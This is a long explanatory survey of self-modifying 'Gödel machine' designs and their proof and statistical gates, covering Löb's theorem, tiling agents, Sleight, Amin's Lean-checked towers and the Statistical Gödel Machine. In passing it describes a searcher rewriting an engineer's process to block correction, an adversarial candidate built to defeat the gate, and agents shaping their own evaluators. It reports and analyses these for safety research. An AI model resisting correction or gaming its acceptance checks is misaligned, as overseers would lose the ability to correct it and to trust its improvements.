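Weaver credits Yudkowsky and Herreshoff with two constructions of an infinite chain of agents in which each can justify activating the next and no agent's deductive power falls below a set level. He calls them clever but thinks they have a "nonstandard flavor". Fallenstein and Soares build on a related result by Fallenstein, an infinite sequence of sound systems in which each proves that certain theorems of the next are true. These theorems must state that something holds at every step, and a computer must be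 able to check each step, as in "up to step n, the AI does not destroy the world". Such theorems require less trust because it is enough to know that the system that proved them is consistent. If one were false, it would fail at some particular step, and a calculation would reveal the failure, so the system would contradict itself.

Comparisons of expected utility can be put in this form if later utility is discounted and all quantities are computable. For all N and M, the agent compares two totals: the utility from an action's first N steps plus the most that could follow, and the utility from the fallback's first M steps. Such an agent can justify rewrites indefinitely. Fallenstein and Soares tried to adapt their techniques to the Gödel machine but could not, because the Gödel machine uses a strict inequality and is uncertain about what would happen if it carried on.

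### The procrastination paradox

Giving the agent an axiom that its own proofs are reliable would make its system inconsistent, by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. Fallenstein and Soares use an example from Yudkowsky to show how such an agent could go wrong.

The agent wants a button to be pressed and doesn't care when. At each step it can press the button or do nothing, which leaves its code unchanged. It reasons that if it does nothing now, then at the next step it will either press the button or have a proof that the button will be pressed later. Because it trusts its later proofs, it concludes that the button will be pressed in both cases, so it waits. The same reasoning applies at every step, so nobody ever presses the button.

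With ZFC and no added trust, the agent can't complete this argument, so it falls back on pressing the button now. The same obstacle blocks both harmless rewrites and this harmful one, and any remedy has to permit the harmless ones while still blocking this one. Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky and others designed a probabilistic system to get around the obstacle, but Fallenstein found nearly the same paradox in it, so using probabilities doesn't automatically solve the problem.

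A known deadline would stop the regress, because the agent at the last step has no later agent to rely on, but not every Gödel machine has a known deadline.

### Proving that a proof will exist

Weaver instead tries changing what the machine must prove before it acts. One could let it act on a proof of "A is provable" as well as on a proof of A. This is enough for the assistant's report and for the astronomically long proof. But the machine might prove "A is true or A is provable" without proving either half, and then it still couldn't act.

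Weaver adds a predicate, *assertible*, which applies to a statement that has a perfect rational justification. The machine may infer from A that A is assertible, but no general rule lets it infer A from the assertibility of A. It also cannot assume that every statement about assertibility is either true or false. The resulting system can prove that all its theorems and its own consistency are assertible without being blocked by Löb's theorem. The machine may then act whenever it proves that A is assertible, which resolves all the cases above.

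However, the base axioms must be true, not merely consistent. Weaver gives an example of consistent but false axioms from which the extended system proves that "0 = 1" is assertible. Every other statement is then assertible too, so the machine would be free to do anything.

A successor that acts on its own is harder to approve than an assistant. Weaver's simplest answer is to let the second agent think but not act, which for a self-rewriting machine could mean restricting which parts of its code it may change. He also offers a construction for successors that do act. The first agent may act if it proves that acting makes success assertible κ₁ times over, meaning that it is assertible that it is assertible, and so on, that the goal will be achieved. The second agent needs κ₁ − 1 levels, the third needs κ₁ − 2, and so on. The first agent knows that whatever the second proves is assertible,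 which adds the one level it needs to approve the second. The levels never run out because the axioms don't give κ₁ a definite value. Weaver suggests thinking of κ₁ as an unspecified, very large number, and he doubts that the problem as posed has any standard solution.

*Working through a small tiling result*, a post from May 2025, uses a similar idea in a simpler setting. A program may be asked whether it would like some chocolate, or whether it accepts another program as its successor. Its designers want the program and all its successors to take the chocolate. If the program accepts a successor only when it can prove that the successor and all later ones will take the chocolate, Löb's theorem prevents it from accepting a copy of itself. The post therefore redefines a good program as one that takes the chocolate and accepts only successors that are *provably* good in this same sense. The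 program can now prove itself good almost trivially, because its code accepts only successors that come with a proof that they are good.

Someone who trusts the axioms can conclude that every successor will take the chocolate, but the program itself can't. The post also acknowledges that the method is brittle. For example, the program rejects a successor that would accept a proof that a proof exists in place of the proof itself.

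The method also depends on the chocolate being taken at every step. Suppose the goal is again for somebody to press a button eventually, and call a program good if it either presses the button or hands over to a provably good successor. A program that always waits and hands over to a copy of itself is good if and only if it is provably good. Löb's theorem implies that any statement provably equivalent to its own provability can be proved, so the program counts as good even though it never presses the button, and the procrastination paradox returns. Weaver's construction seems open to the same problem, because it requires only that the second agent act in some way, and activating a third agent counts as acting.

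### Changing the logic of belief

Another possibility is to drop one of the assumptions behind Löb's theorem. Ahrenbach (2024), in *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, applies the theorem to the logics that philosophers and game theorists use for knowledge and belief. It follows for any agent that meets four conditions:

- It can consider self-referential sentences, such as "If I know this sentence is true, then 1 + 1 = 2".
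- If it believes P and believes that P implies Q, it believes Q.
- It believes everything that the logic proves.
- If it believes P, it believes that it believes P.

Several popular logics meet all four conditions and therefore fail. The standard logic of knowledge also includes the axiom that whatever an agent knows is true, and Löb's theorem then implies that the agent knows every statement. The standard logic of belief assumes that an agent never believes a contradiction, but the theorem implies that it does. Ahrenbach proposes two weaker logics that avoid these results.

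Designers who are free to decide what "belief" means can choose such a logic. It is less clear how that would help a machine with a proof gate, because designers cannot drop the corresponding conditions for proof. For instance, if a proof exists, a mechanical check can confirm it, and any axioms strong enough for ordinary arithmetic can reproduce that check.

### Agents that weigh probabilities instead

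Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) drop the requirement of proof in *Understanding Trust*. They start from Stuart Armstrong's observation that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning, and look for conditions under which an agent that maximises expected utility would choose not to modify itself. A set of properties *tiles* if an agent that has them is not motivated to change them over time, so they repeat from one moment to the next like tiles on a floor.

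Their agents use *updateless decision theory*, which Wei Dai proposed. An updateless agent takes the action it would have wanted to commit to before making its observations. One version chooses its responses to all possible observations at once. Demski and colleagues assume that the environment rewards only outward behaviour, so a robot that alters its circuits with a soldering iron does no better than one that pretends to and then behaves identically. The agent therefore never strictly prefers to rewrite itself.

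Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying, because an agent that has worked out all its future choices doesn't need to trust a successor. A realistic agent can't predict exactly what a more capable successor will do, so they prove a second theorem for an agent that makes each choice separately. This theorem needs stronger assumptions. Each rewrite may change the response to only one observation, and can't force further rewrites. The agent must also estimate the value of its future best choice as accurately as if it already knew what that choice was. They consider this last assumption a weakness of the result, and compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before knowing which move it is.

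*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* (2026) relaxes that assumption. If the agent's estimate can be too low by up to ε, then a rewrite can seem better than the best alternative by at most ε, and the later steps of the proof don't enlarge the error. For an agent that learns from experience, the average error shrinks towards zero under further conditions, which the agent can meet by, for example, trying every combination of actions forever, though less and less often. The bound applies to how good a single rewrite seems, not to the total loss over a long chain of rewrites, where Tětek and colleagues found that small errors can grow. Each rewrite can still change only one response.

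Demski's *Understanding Trust: Project Update* describes a follow-up paper, *Communication & Trust*, that treats every action as having some chance of disrupting the agent's computation. This is closer to how a physical machine works, because rewriting is no longer a special action that always succeeds.

These theorems show when an agent has no reason to change itself, but not that it can recognise a better successor. Some researchers have given up on exact guarantees about successors. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026), for example, settles for approximate trust over a limited period.

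### What the obstacle does to the first goal

As long as the obstacle remains, a Gödel machine may keep its initial utility function simply because it keeps almost everything else too. It could still replace that function with an equivalent formula, but it may have to reject nearly every rewrite that changes how it searches for or judges proofs, including many its designers would welcome.

The machine also can't reach stronger axioms on its own, so in general somebody has to supply them from outside. If it uses T₃, it can't prove that T₃ is sound, let alone the stronger T₄. Even if its designers find it obvious that T₃ is consistent, the machine can't rely on this. A record of checking a million proofs without finding a contradiction helps only if the machine's axioms already connect that record to the reliability of later proofs.

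An axiom stating that the machine's own proofs are reliable could dislodge the first goal, but only by making the axioms contradictory.

A real solution would make the goal more durable, even if the goal was wrong. In Fallenstein and Soares's proof, expected utility can be any function with values from 0 to 1 that the agent can define in set theory. The argument for trusting the successor is the same whether that function counts letters delivered or letters lost. If the chocolate were poison, the program would still accept only successors that took it.

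Suppose the letter sorter still counts letters per hour, with a written score of 100 and an intended score of 10. If the obstacle blocks its deeper rewrites, it remains a fairly slow program that its engineers understand. If somebody overcomes the obstacle, the sorter might go through a thousand approved successors and reach a written score of 5,000. Every successor would still count letters per hour, since none would have lost that goal through a reasoning error. Demski and colleagues want tiling theorems so that an AI system's safeguards survive its self-modifications. They treat choosing which properties to preserve as a separate problem, which depends on when people would be justified in trusting the system.

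## Two attempts to build it: Sleight and a reflective interpreter checked by Lean

The theorems so far concern theoretical machines. A working Gödel machine needs software that can inspect and change itself as it runs, and proofs about that software. Bas Steunebrink, a researcher in Schmidhuber's group at the Swiss AI lab IDSIA, worked on both with Schmidhuber from about 2011 to 2013. He got much further with the software than with the proofs.

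### Sleight, a machine that can read itself

Steunebrink described the work to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a collaborator on the project, in *Bas Steunebrink on Self-Reflective Programming*. His design has a solver and a searcher, as in Schmidhuber's paper. They run side by side, so a *scheduler* divides the processor's time between them. The searcher can also read and rewrite the scheduler, so if it proves that giving the solver more time would increase utility, it can change the shares.

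Ordinary programming languages make this hard. Programmers once wrote self-changing code to save expensive memory, but it caused so many errors that modern languages mostly hide a program's internals from the program itself. Steunebrink therefore built his own system, Sleight, with a compiler that translates programs from the language Scheme and a *virtual machine*, a program that acts as a computer to run the translated code. Running code can inspect and change the virtual machine's internal registers, including the list of function calls in progress and the value of every variable. Sleight keeps all code in variables, so a program can also read and rewrite its own source.

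It matters when a program can do this. Steunebrink imagines a machine that has complete access to itself but little control over timing, because it can adjust its registers only at 2:00 every night. A Gödel machine in that position would have to prove that a rewrite found at noon would still be worth making fourteen hours later. Sleight divides its work into tiny blocks and lets a program intervene between any two of them. On an average desktop computer of the time, this gave about 50 million opportunities a second.

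A program that reads its own memory may change that memory as it reads. Schmidhuber's state2theorem would do nothing in this situation, but Sleight normally pauses the process being inspected. It can also resume that process at once and let the observer watch it change, even when the observer is watching itself. Steunebrink found this case especially interesting because automated reasoning usually assumes that its data will not change.

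Earlier self-inspecting languages, such as 3-Lisp, were based on a *reflective tower* of interpreters, which are programs that run other programs. Each interpreter runs on another one a floor above, and a program that goes up a floor can redefine the rules by which the floor below works. In theory the tower has no top, but any real version has to end in an interpreter that programs can't inspect or change. Steunebrink also disliked the theory, because if there is always another floor, the rules that give programs their meaning have no final basis. Sleight has a single interpreter and a stack of saved interpreter states. To go up a floor, it takes a state off the stack and continues from there, and to go down, it puts the current state on the stack. Steunebrink calls the result a "reflective bungalow".

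A proof searcher needs a foundation like this, since its proofs start from axioms about what each instruction does. On Sleight, those axioms would describe the virtual machine. A Sleight process can easily cripple itself but can't crash the virtual machine, so the virtual machine seems to take the place of the hardware in Schmidhuber's design. The Gödel machine can rewrite everything that runs on the virtual machine, but someone outside has to fix any bug in the virtual machine itself.

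### What Steunebrink left unfinished

At the time of the interview, Steunebrink thought the problem of inspecting and changing running code "can be considered solved". He was still working on the next step, writing Sleight's rules of operation into a program that Sleight itself runs, so that the searcher could reason from them. The rules were extremely simple, but he thought Löb's theorem might be an obstacle. He also didn't know how well existing theorem provers would work on code that was currently running, had limited time and memory, and contained the prover. He had built the means to carry out a rewrite but reported no proof that would have allowed one.

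He also warned that if an agent modifies its own software, there may be "no way back", and a mistake could disable it. Changing a copy instead would leave the old program intact, but a flawed and powerful copy might be impossible or unethical to stop.

Steunebrink thought people might have to spend a lot of time with systems like the Gödel machine as they grow, test them occasionally, as schools test children, and correct them where necessary. As a hedge, he was also working on AERA, a system meant to grow from a small initial program.

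His advice is sensible but not easy to follow with a proof gate, because the corrections he has in mind come from outside and would have to bypass the gate or satisfy it. Sleight offers a way to bypass it, because any process can inspect and modify any other. An engineer's process could pause the searcher and replace its utility function without proving anything. But the searcher could modify the engineer's process in the same way, if it proved that doing so raised utility. Tests reveal only faults that already affect behaviour, so if a fault first appears after an irreversible rewrite, they would reveal it too late to undo the change.

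Steunebrink, Swan and Nivel (2022) later outlined Holon, a system that works out the properties of a whole from those of its parts. They require such a system to be able to determine whether a desired property can be preserved, which is less ambitious than requiring a proof of higher utility. A gate could use only this preservation check to decide whether to accept a rewrite.

### Substrate, gate and proposer

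The computer scientist Nada Amin proposes gates of this kind in *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* (2026). Reflective towers were elegant, but it was nearly impossible to prove anything about programs that ran in them. In 1998 Mitchell Wand showed why for one setting. Normally a programmer can replace "1 + 2" with "3" anywhere. If other code can inspect the program's text, that code may behave differently after the replacement, so only renaming variables is still safe. Researchers mostly turned to more limited tools instead.

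Amin thinks it is time to try again, because proof checkers have become practical for large systems and language models can now write both a change and its proof. The approach has three components. The *substrate* is the system that changes, such as an interpreter. The *gate* is ideally a small, trusted, mechanical checker. The *proposer* suggests a change and supplies the evidence the gate requires. It can be a person, a language model or a search procedure, and nobody has to trust it.

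A Gödel machine has a substrate, a gate and a proposer, but the substrate includes the other two. Amin keeps the three separate. In the main example, the substrate is a tower of interpreters, and the gate relies on Lean, which the programs in the tower cannot modify.

### Why 24 passes and 48 does not

Programs in the tower put the function first, so (+ 1 2) means "apply + to 1 and 2" and evaluates to 3. By the same rule, (2 3 4) means "apply 2 to 3 and 4", which fails because 2 isn't a function. The rule for applying functions is stored as data one level up, under the name *base-apply*, and a program can propose to replace it.

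Suppose a program proposes a new rule that multiplies all the items together if the first is a number, and otherwise does what the old rule did. The gate accepts the change only with a Lean proof that the new rule is a *conservative extension* of the original, meaning that it gives the same result for every call on which the original succeeds. Such a proof exists here because the original rule never succeeds when the first item is a number, and the new rule falls back on the original in every other case. After the change, (2 3 4) evaluates to 24 and (+ 1 2) still evaluates to 3.

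A second proposal would double every numerical result, so (+ 1 2) would evaluate to 6. This is not a conservative extension, so no proof exists and the gate rejects the proposal.

| Rule in force | (2 3 4) | (+ 1 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | fails | 3 |
| Multiplication added | 24 | 3 |
| Multiplication and doubling added | 48 | 6 |

Amin has published a compact version of this example, *lean-emerald*, under the name namin. Its gate holds a list of approved changes, each with a proof that Lean has checked. With only multiplication on the list, the gate stops at the second row of the table. If the gate accepts everything, the program reaches the third row. The code also includes a general theorem that any program that worked under the original interpreter, and doesn't itself use reflection, still gives the same value after any number of approved changes. Another theorem shows that programs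 without reflection give the same results whichever gate is in force, which recovers some of the reasoning that Wand's result ruled out.

### Changing the gate through the gate above

The policy that a gate applies is also data, stored one level up. A program can change that policy by going through the gate at the higher level, whose own policy is stored another level up, and so on.

namin's *lean-grey* shows what has to be fixed. Programs there replace a policy by picking another from a table. Its main theorem assumes that every policy in the tower and in the table is *universally sound*, meaning that it admits only conservative extensions, whatever rule is currently in force. On that assumption, no program can break the old behaviour, however many levels it climbs and however often it swaps policies.

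The theorem assumes that the table contains no bad policies, so it does not rely on the higher gates to keep them out. Without this assumption it fails. The code includes a proved counterexample in which a policy that accepts everything lets a program install a rule that overwrites the built-in functions with 0. The theorem also does not cover one of the project's own demonstrations, which starts with a policy that rejects everything, switches to the one that accepts everything, and then adds multiplication. The result is harmless only because adding multiplication is harmless.

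So somebody has to check the table before the tower starts running. Amin's code does not settle whether a program in the tower could do this itself. A level can verify changes to the level below it but not to itself. According to the code's documentation, a Gödel-style theorem is expected to show that no program can verify the whole arrangement from inside, but nobody had yet formalised it in the project.

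A companion program, *climber*, lets a system strengthen its own logic. It begins with a small propositional logic, T₀, that provably cannot derive a statement of its own consistency. A proposer, which can be a language model, suggests a new axiom scheme and a Lean proof that the scheme is true. If Lean accepts the proof, the scheme becomes part of the logic. One such scheme is "if T₀ proves P, then P", which lets the system derive the statement that T₀ is consistent.

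A Gödel machine cannot make this move by itself because of the Löbian obstacle. Here the stronger axioms come from Lean, which is outside the system and can prove that T₀ is sound. The example is tiny, with only one such step so far, and a longer series of steps could never go beyond what Lean can prove. But it shows that a program, rather than a person, can supply the stronger axioms that a Gödel machine needs from outside.

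### A commitment without a utility function

Amin's gate has no utility function. It checks only whether a change meets a specification, not whether the change is an improvement. A rule that added the numbers, making (2 3 4) equal 9, would pass as easily as one that multiplied them. A rule that gave the same results more slowly would apparently pass too, since the theorems compare results and not running times. A Gödel machine would reject the slower rule. In Amin's design, a person or another program has to decide which changes are worth proposing, and can change the criteria for that decision without any proof.

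The specification still limits which repairs the system can make, as a utility function does in a Gödel machine. The system can repair calls that fail, but not calls that succeed with the wrong answer. Suppose the original interpreter had a bug and evaluated (+ 1 2) to 4. Correcting it to 3 would change the result of a call that used to succeed, so the correction would not be a conservative extension, and the gate would reject it for the same reason that it rejects doubling.

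How much becomes permanent depends on what the gate compares a proposal with. In *lean-emerald*, the gate compares it with the original rule. That rule gave (2 3 4) no value, so a later proposal could change the result from 24 to 9. In *lean-grey*, a sound policy protects whatever rule is currently in force. Once a program has added multiplication, 24 is as permanent as the original results, even if adding multiplication was a mistake. Comparing with the original rule keeps later choices open, but then programs written after a change can't rely on that change.

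A person can edit the specification and restart the tower. Nothing in the design would lead the substrate to prevent this, whereas a utility function might.

### The objection that nobody could find the proofs

Amin's example needs proofs only about an interpreter with a few simple rules, whereas a Gödel machine needs proofs about its whole future. Sceptics have long doubted that any searcher could find them. Michael Zhang, a doctoral student at Toronto, writes that assuming such a searcher almost feels like cheating. If a Gödel machine would amount to general intelligence, building one must be as hard as building general intelligence, and nearly all the difficulty lies in the searcher, since the solver is only a starting point.

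Between 2003 and 2006 Schmidhuber often heard a simpler version of this objection, that AI systems couldn't prove non-trivial theorems without human help at crucial points. He cited the four colour theorem in reply and said that existing provers didn't use his proof techniques or his search method. He added that people face the same limits where proofs are hard to find, and that some tasks and axioms allow very short proofs of a target theorem.

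These replies were weak at the time. People had devised the proof of the four colour theorem and used computers to work through its many cases, so that proof was poor evidence that a machine could find one alone. A better search method helps little if its constant factor makes the search take longer than the age of the universe. Short proofs for specially constructed tasks are little evidence that useful tasks have short proofs too.

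Later events have supported Schmidhuber better than his arguments did. Xena's *FLT* (2026) reported that in September 2026 one of Anthropic's internal models wrote a complete Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, the last of a well-known list of 100 theorems that had served as a benchmark for twenty years. The same month OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, and Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) says OpenAI had fully formulated it in Lean. By October, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues had written in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (2026) that AI had become "remarkably good at proving theorems", both formally and informally.

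The 17-million-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that a 76,000-line version appeared five days later. The first proof a searcher finds may therefore be hundreds of times longer than necessary, and the mechanical checker in a proof gate will still accept it.

Alpöge did guide Claude for months, and a Gödel machine's searcher would have no mathematician to help it. But *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) relays *Quanta*'s comparison with OpenAI's October release, in which most of the results came from a single prompt. The objection that machines can't prove hard theorems unaided no longer holds.

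Searching for proofs also uses up part of a Gödel machine's lifetime, and compiling a long proof can take a lot of memory. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard wrote on Xena that he ran out of memory when he tried to compile the 13 million lines of the Fermat proof, and Anthropic had to lend him a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes. But few rewrites should need a proof that large.

Running the code that contains a proof also creates a new risk for the gate. Buzzard compiled the code in a sandbox because AI-written code could in theory delete his files. The Lean and Mathlib communities checked the Riemann proof in an inert exported form, so that malicious code in the source files could not interfere. Breitner reports that Lean now has an "arena" of 36 checkers. All these precautions keep the proof away from the program that checks it. In a Gödel machine both are in the same memory, and the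 only barrier between them is that just a small set of instructions can write to the proof.

### Proofs about the world need a model of the world

A target theorem, unlike the Riemann hypothesis, is about a program, its environment and the reward the program will receive. Someone has to define all three before even the best prover can start.

This is laborious even within mathematics. Buzzard notes that just stating the Hodge conjecture in Lean took more than 10,000 lines on top of the existing library. Another AI system proved the classification of finite simple groups, whose statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all of them carefully. He considers the system's proof by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right.

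That kind of evidence doesn't carry over to a Gödel machine. Buzzard gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks correct but accidentally allows a, b and c to be zero. That version is false, so nobody can prove it, and the failure would reveal the mistake. A mistake in an axiom wouldn't be revealed this way, because the machine never has to prove its axioms. A stronger prover may only find the harmful rewrites that the axiom allows sooner.

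Schmidhuber defended using proofs in an uncertain world by pointing out that the machine learning literature is full of proofs about methods that deal with uncertainty. But those proofs rest on assumptions, for example that the data all come from one unchanging distribution. They show that a method works if the assumptions hold, so a machine that used them would need an axiom that those assumptions are true.

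Engineers who use Lean for working software face the same gap on a smaller scale. Amazon's cloud division has a language called Cedar for deciding who may access what. According to Lean's website, its engineers write a model of Cedar in Lean, prove security properties of the model, and then run the model and the real code on the same inputs to check that they agree. The proofs cover only the model, and testing connects it to the code that customers use. A Gödel machine would also need to connect its model of the environment to the real environment, but the postal company can't repeat a test on its customers under identical conditions.

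How much this matters depends on the rewrite. Suppose the letter sorter finds a routine that picks the same bin for every possible image in half the time. Proving that takes only reasoning about code and arithmetic, which an AI prover might now do with little computation. To reach a target theorem, the machine would need only a few more facts, chiefly that finishing sooner doesn't reduce its reward and that the change doesn't interfere with its later proof search. Now suppose it finds a routine that reads untidy handwriting better. Reasoning about the code can't prove that this routine earns more reward, because that depends on how people write. The designers must either supply a statistical model of handwriting, and accept the consequences if the model is wrong, or let the machine try the routine on real letters and adopt it without a proof.

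## The Statistical Gödel Machine, and what any gate can guarantee

Testing a routine on real letters is much easier than proving anything about handwriting, but a worse routine can win by luck if its batch of letters is neatly written. A machine that tries hundreds of routines will eventually install one that was only lucky. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) presents a gate designed for this situation. It accepts a change based on a statistical test instead of a proof, and it limits the probability of making even one mistake in the whole run.

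### A certificate in place of a proof

The Statistical Gödel Machine (SGM) scores a program s by

U(s) = E[ r(s, Z) ]

where Z is a random test case from a fixed distribution and r is a score between 0 and 1. For the letter sorter, r could be 1 if a letter goes into the right bin and 0 if it doesn't. A candidate c improves on the current program s if U(c) − U(s) is above zero. Accepting a candidate that isn't an improvement is a *false commitment*, even if the two programs are equally good.

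A target theorem takes account of everything a successor will later do to itself. SGM compares the two programs only as they are now, so every later rewrite needs a test of its own. Each test goes through these steps:

1. A proposer, which can be any program or person, suggests changes and may screen them on development data.
2. The system picks one candidate and freezes it, along with the current program, the scoring rule and the test.
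3. It sets aside part of its error budget before it sees any confirmation data.
4. It runs both programs on fresh cases and installs the candidate only if the evidence reaches a threshold.
5. It records the result and what it spent. A failed attempt gets no refund.

The fresh cases matter because the best of a hundred candidates on the development data probably owes part of its score to luck.

### Spending the error budget

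Suppose the designers accept a 5 per cent risk of making any false commitment. They can't test every candidate at the 5 per cent level. If they tested 40 useless candidates and the tests were independent, the chance of accepting at least one would be 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or 87 per cent.

SGM instead divides a total budget δ among the attempts. When nobody knows how many attempts there will be, attempt k can have the error allowance

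αₖ = δ / [k(k + 1)]

The shares are 1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on, which add up to 1, so the machine can keep making attempts forever without the total exceeding δ. If the designers know there will be at most K attempts, they can use δ/(k × H_K), where H_K is 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/K. With a limit of ten attempts, the tenth gets nearly four times the allowance it would get under the open-ended formula.

The test can work like a series of bets. The gate starts with a wealth of 1 and stakes a fifth of its current wealth on each letter. If only the new routine sorts the letter correctly, the wealth is multiplied by 1.2. If only the old routine does, it is multiplied by 0.8, and otherwise it stays the same. When the new routine is no better, these bets are fair or unfavourable, so the wealth has at most a 1 in 40 chance of ever reaching 40. The gate can therefore accept the candidate as soon as the wealth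 reaches 1/αₖ, however often it checks.

With δ = 0.05, the thresholds rise as follows.

| Attempt | Error allowance | Wealth needed | Wins needed against 10 losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.025 | 40 | 33 |
| 2 | 0.0083 | 120 | 39 |
| 3 | 0.0042 | 240 | 43 |
| 10 | 0.00045 | 2,200 | 55 |

Suppose a new routine wins on 40 letters and loses on 10. The wealth is then 1.2⁴⁰ × 0.8¹⁰, or about 158. That is enough for the gate to accept the new routine on the first or second attempt, but on the third it would keep the old one unless results from more letters raised the wealth enough.

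If each test is valid given everything that happened before it, adding up the allowances shows that the probability of the machine ever making a false commitment is at most δ. The candidates don't have to be independent, so later ones may build on earlier results.

Confirming a small improvement takes many test cases. For a simpler test with a sample size fixed in advance, Wu and colleagues give a formula for a sufficient number of cases. By this formula, about 2,400 cases are enough for a 90 per cent chance of accepting a gain of 0.1 on the first attempt, and about 3,700 are enough on the tenth. A gain of 0.01 takes a hundred times as many.

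### What SGM keeps fixed

The guarantee of improvement assumes a fixed utility function U. If U stays the same and the machine changes only by installing accepted candidates, every accepted change raises U with probability at least 1 − δ. The machine may still accept no changes, and it may not end up with the best possible program.

SGM keeps U the same by putting the evaluator, the confirmation data, the test code and the record of how much error budget has been used in a protected layer that candidates cannot rewrite. A Gödel machine could replace all of these after finding a suitable proof. SGM can't use a certificate from the old scoring rule to justify a new rule, because the certificate covers only scores under the old one. Its utility function is therefore fixed by design, and only people can change it.

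### What the experiments found

Wu and colleagues tested the gate on a program that estimates areas under curves by dividing them into intervals. Each candidate changes the number of intervals, and the score is the share of 36 areas that the program estimates to within 0.001. Because they could calculate every score exactly, they knew which changes were real improvements. They ran each policy 2,000 times, with 40 rounds per run.

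| Policy | Runs with a false commitment | Final score | Comparisons per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept whatever wins on eight test cases | 76.5% | 75.8% | 320 |
| Test each change at the 5% level | 0% | 77.7% | 2,634 |
| SGM, 5% for the whole run | 0% | 77.7% | 2,848 |
| Reject everything | 0% | 47.2% | 0 |

Careful testing clearly helped here, but sharing out the budget didn't. Testing each change separately at the 5 per cent level worked equally well with fewer comparisons. When the researchers required accuracy to within 0.0001, even the eight-case policy made no mistakes, so the extra testing didn't help.

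In a second experiment with simulated gains, the budget did reduce false commitments. SGM made one in 0.15 to 0.2 per cent of runs, compared with 3.35 to 3.95 per cent for separate tests. But nearly all the false commitments it avoided were to changes with no effect, and it also missed more good changes. When the largest available gain was 0.1, it accepted about 0.3 improvements per run, compared with about 1.3 for separate tests. On the tenth attempt, it had less than a 5 per cent chance of confirming a gain of 0.1 that had passed screening. This was partly because of the particular bet, but no test with the same error allowance and limit of 512 observations could have had more than a 15 per cent chance.

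The third experiment used a real learning system, an image classifier that proposed changes to its learning rate. Each confirmation test compared the candidate with the current version on 25,000 random draws from a fixed pool of images. On the first attempt, only the candidate was right in 3,941 draws and only the current version in 954, so the gate installed the candidate. On the second, the counts were 401 and 405, and the gate rejected the candidate. A later check on separate images found that the first candidate had improved accuracy by 12 percentage points and that the rejected one would have improved it by 0.04. This shows the procedure can run from start to finish, but two attempts are far too few to measure a long-run error rate.

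### When the agent affects its own evidence

The guarantee also needs valid test cases, and a machine acting in the world can change where those cases come from. If a faster sorter attracts customers with untidy handwriting, last month's letters no longer represent next month's. In *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates*, Sengupta (2026) adapts SGM's gate for an agent that produces its own data and helps shape its own evaluator. He treats it as an open conjecture whether the guarantees survive under those conditions, and points out that a theorem's conclusion may still be true when its assumptions fail, but is no longer proved. He left this gate out of the live coding tests because it took too long.

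Even when the reward and the mix of tasks are fixed, a gate can become unable to confirm improvements while improvements are still possible. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that rewrite the prompts, code and tools around a fixed language model. Its gate accepts a rewrite only if the gain on tasks the agent used to fail outweighs the largest possible loss on the others. Suppose the agent fails 10 per cent of its tasks, the gate allows an average change of 0.05 on the rest, and measurement error takes up another 0.02. Once the agent's average reward reaches 1 − 0.9 × 0.05 − 0.02 = 0.935, the gate can't confirm any further improvement. A gate that measures each candidate's actual losses can confirm improvements beyond that point, but it requires more testing.

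### The candidate that does the opposite

All these gates miss improvements. Moser and colleagues prove that, for programs in general, no computable gate that always reaches a verdict can accept every improvement and reject every non-improvement. A gate can easily do either one alone, by accepting everything or rejecting everything.

They again give a program a score of 1 if it outputs 1 on input 0, and 0 otherwise. The current program, p, outputs 0. The candidate, q, contains a copy of the gate and can refer to its own code. It runs that copy on the proposal to replace p with q, then outputs 0 if the gate accepts and 1 if it rejects.

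| Gate's verdict on q | What q outputs | Score of q | Gate's mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept | 0 | 0 | It accepted a non-improvement |
| Reject | 1 | 1 | It rejected an improvement |

The gate is wrong in both cases. A different gate would judge this q correctly but fail on a candidate built from that gate's own code.

Adding randomness to the gate doesn't help. If the gate were right at least two-thirds of the time on every candidate, an ordinary program could check every possible sequence of coin tosses and return the more likely verdict. That program would never be wrong, which the theorem rules out. Hiding the gate's code makes the bad candidate harder to build, but the candidate still exists, and a proposer that sees enough verdicts can learn to predict later ones.

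Requiring the gate to pick just one improvement from a list, instead of judging every candidate, doesn't help either, because the list can consist of copies of p and one program that improves on p only if the gate doesn't choose it.

The guarantees hold again when the gate has limits. Suppose it considers at most B proposals, allows a fixed time for generating each one, and counts only what a candidate outputs within T steps. The gate can then run every candidate for T steps and choose one that scores better than p, if one exists. The contrary candidate no longer works, because running the gate takes more than T steps. The candidate times out and scores 0, so the gate correctly rejects it.

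However, these guarantees concern only the score within T steps. The earlier example satisfies all these limits even though the true score fell with every accepted update, because the gate made no errors on the score it was using.

### Classifiers and verifiers over a million steps

The impossibility theorem is about the worst possible candidate, so a gate might still do well on ordinary ones. In *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, Scrivens (2026) estimates how well two kinds of gate can do over a long run. A *classifier* accepts a candidate if its features look safe, while a *verifier* accepts it only after proving it safe. Over a million steps with a risk budget of 1, the classifier can achieve at most about 87 units of utility and the verifier about 500,000.

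Utility here means the probability of accepting a safe change, added up over all the steps. If every proposal were safe, 87 would be the expected number accepted. The figures depend on several assumptions:

- In the features that the classifier uses, safe and unsafe changes form two overlapping bell curves whose centres are one standard deviation apart.
- The probabilities of accepting an unsafe change add up to at most 1 over the run, which allows one in a million per step.
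- The verifier never accepts an unsafe change and accepts half of the safe ones.
- An *oracle*, a slow but authoritative check, already determines which changes are safe.

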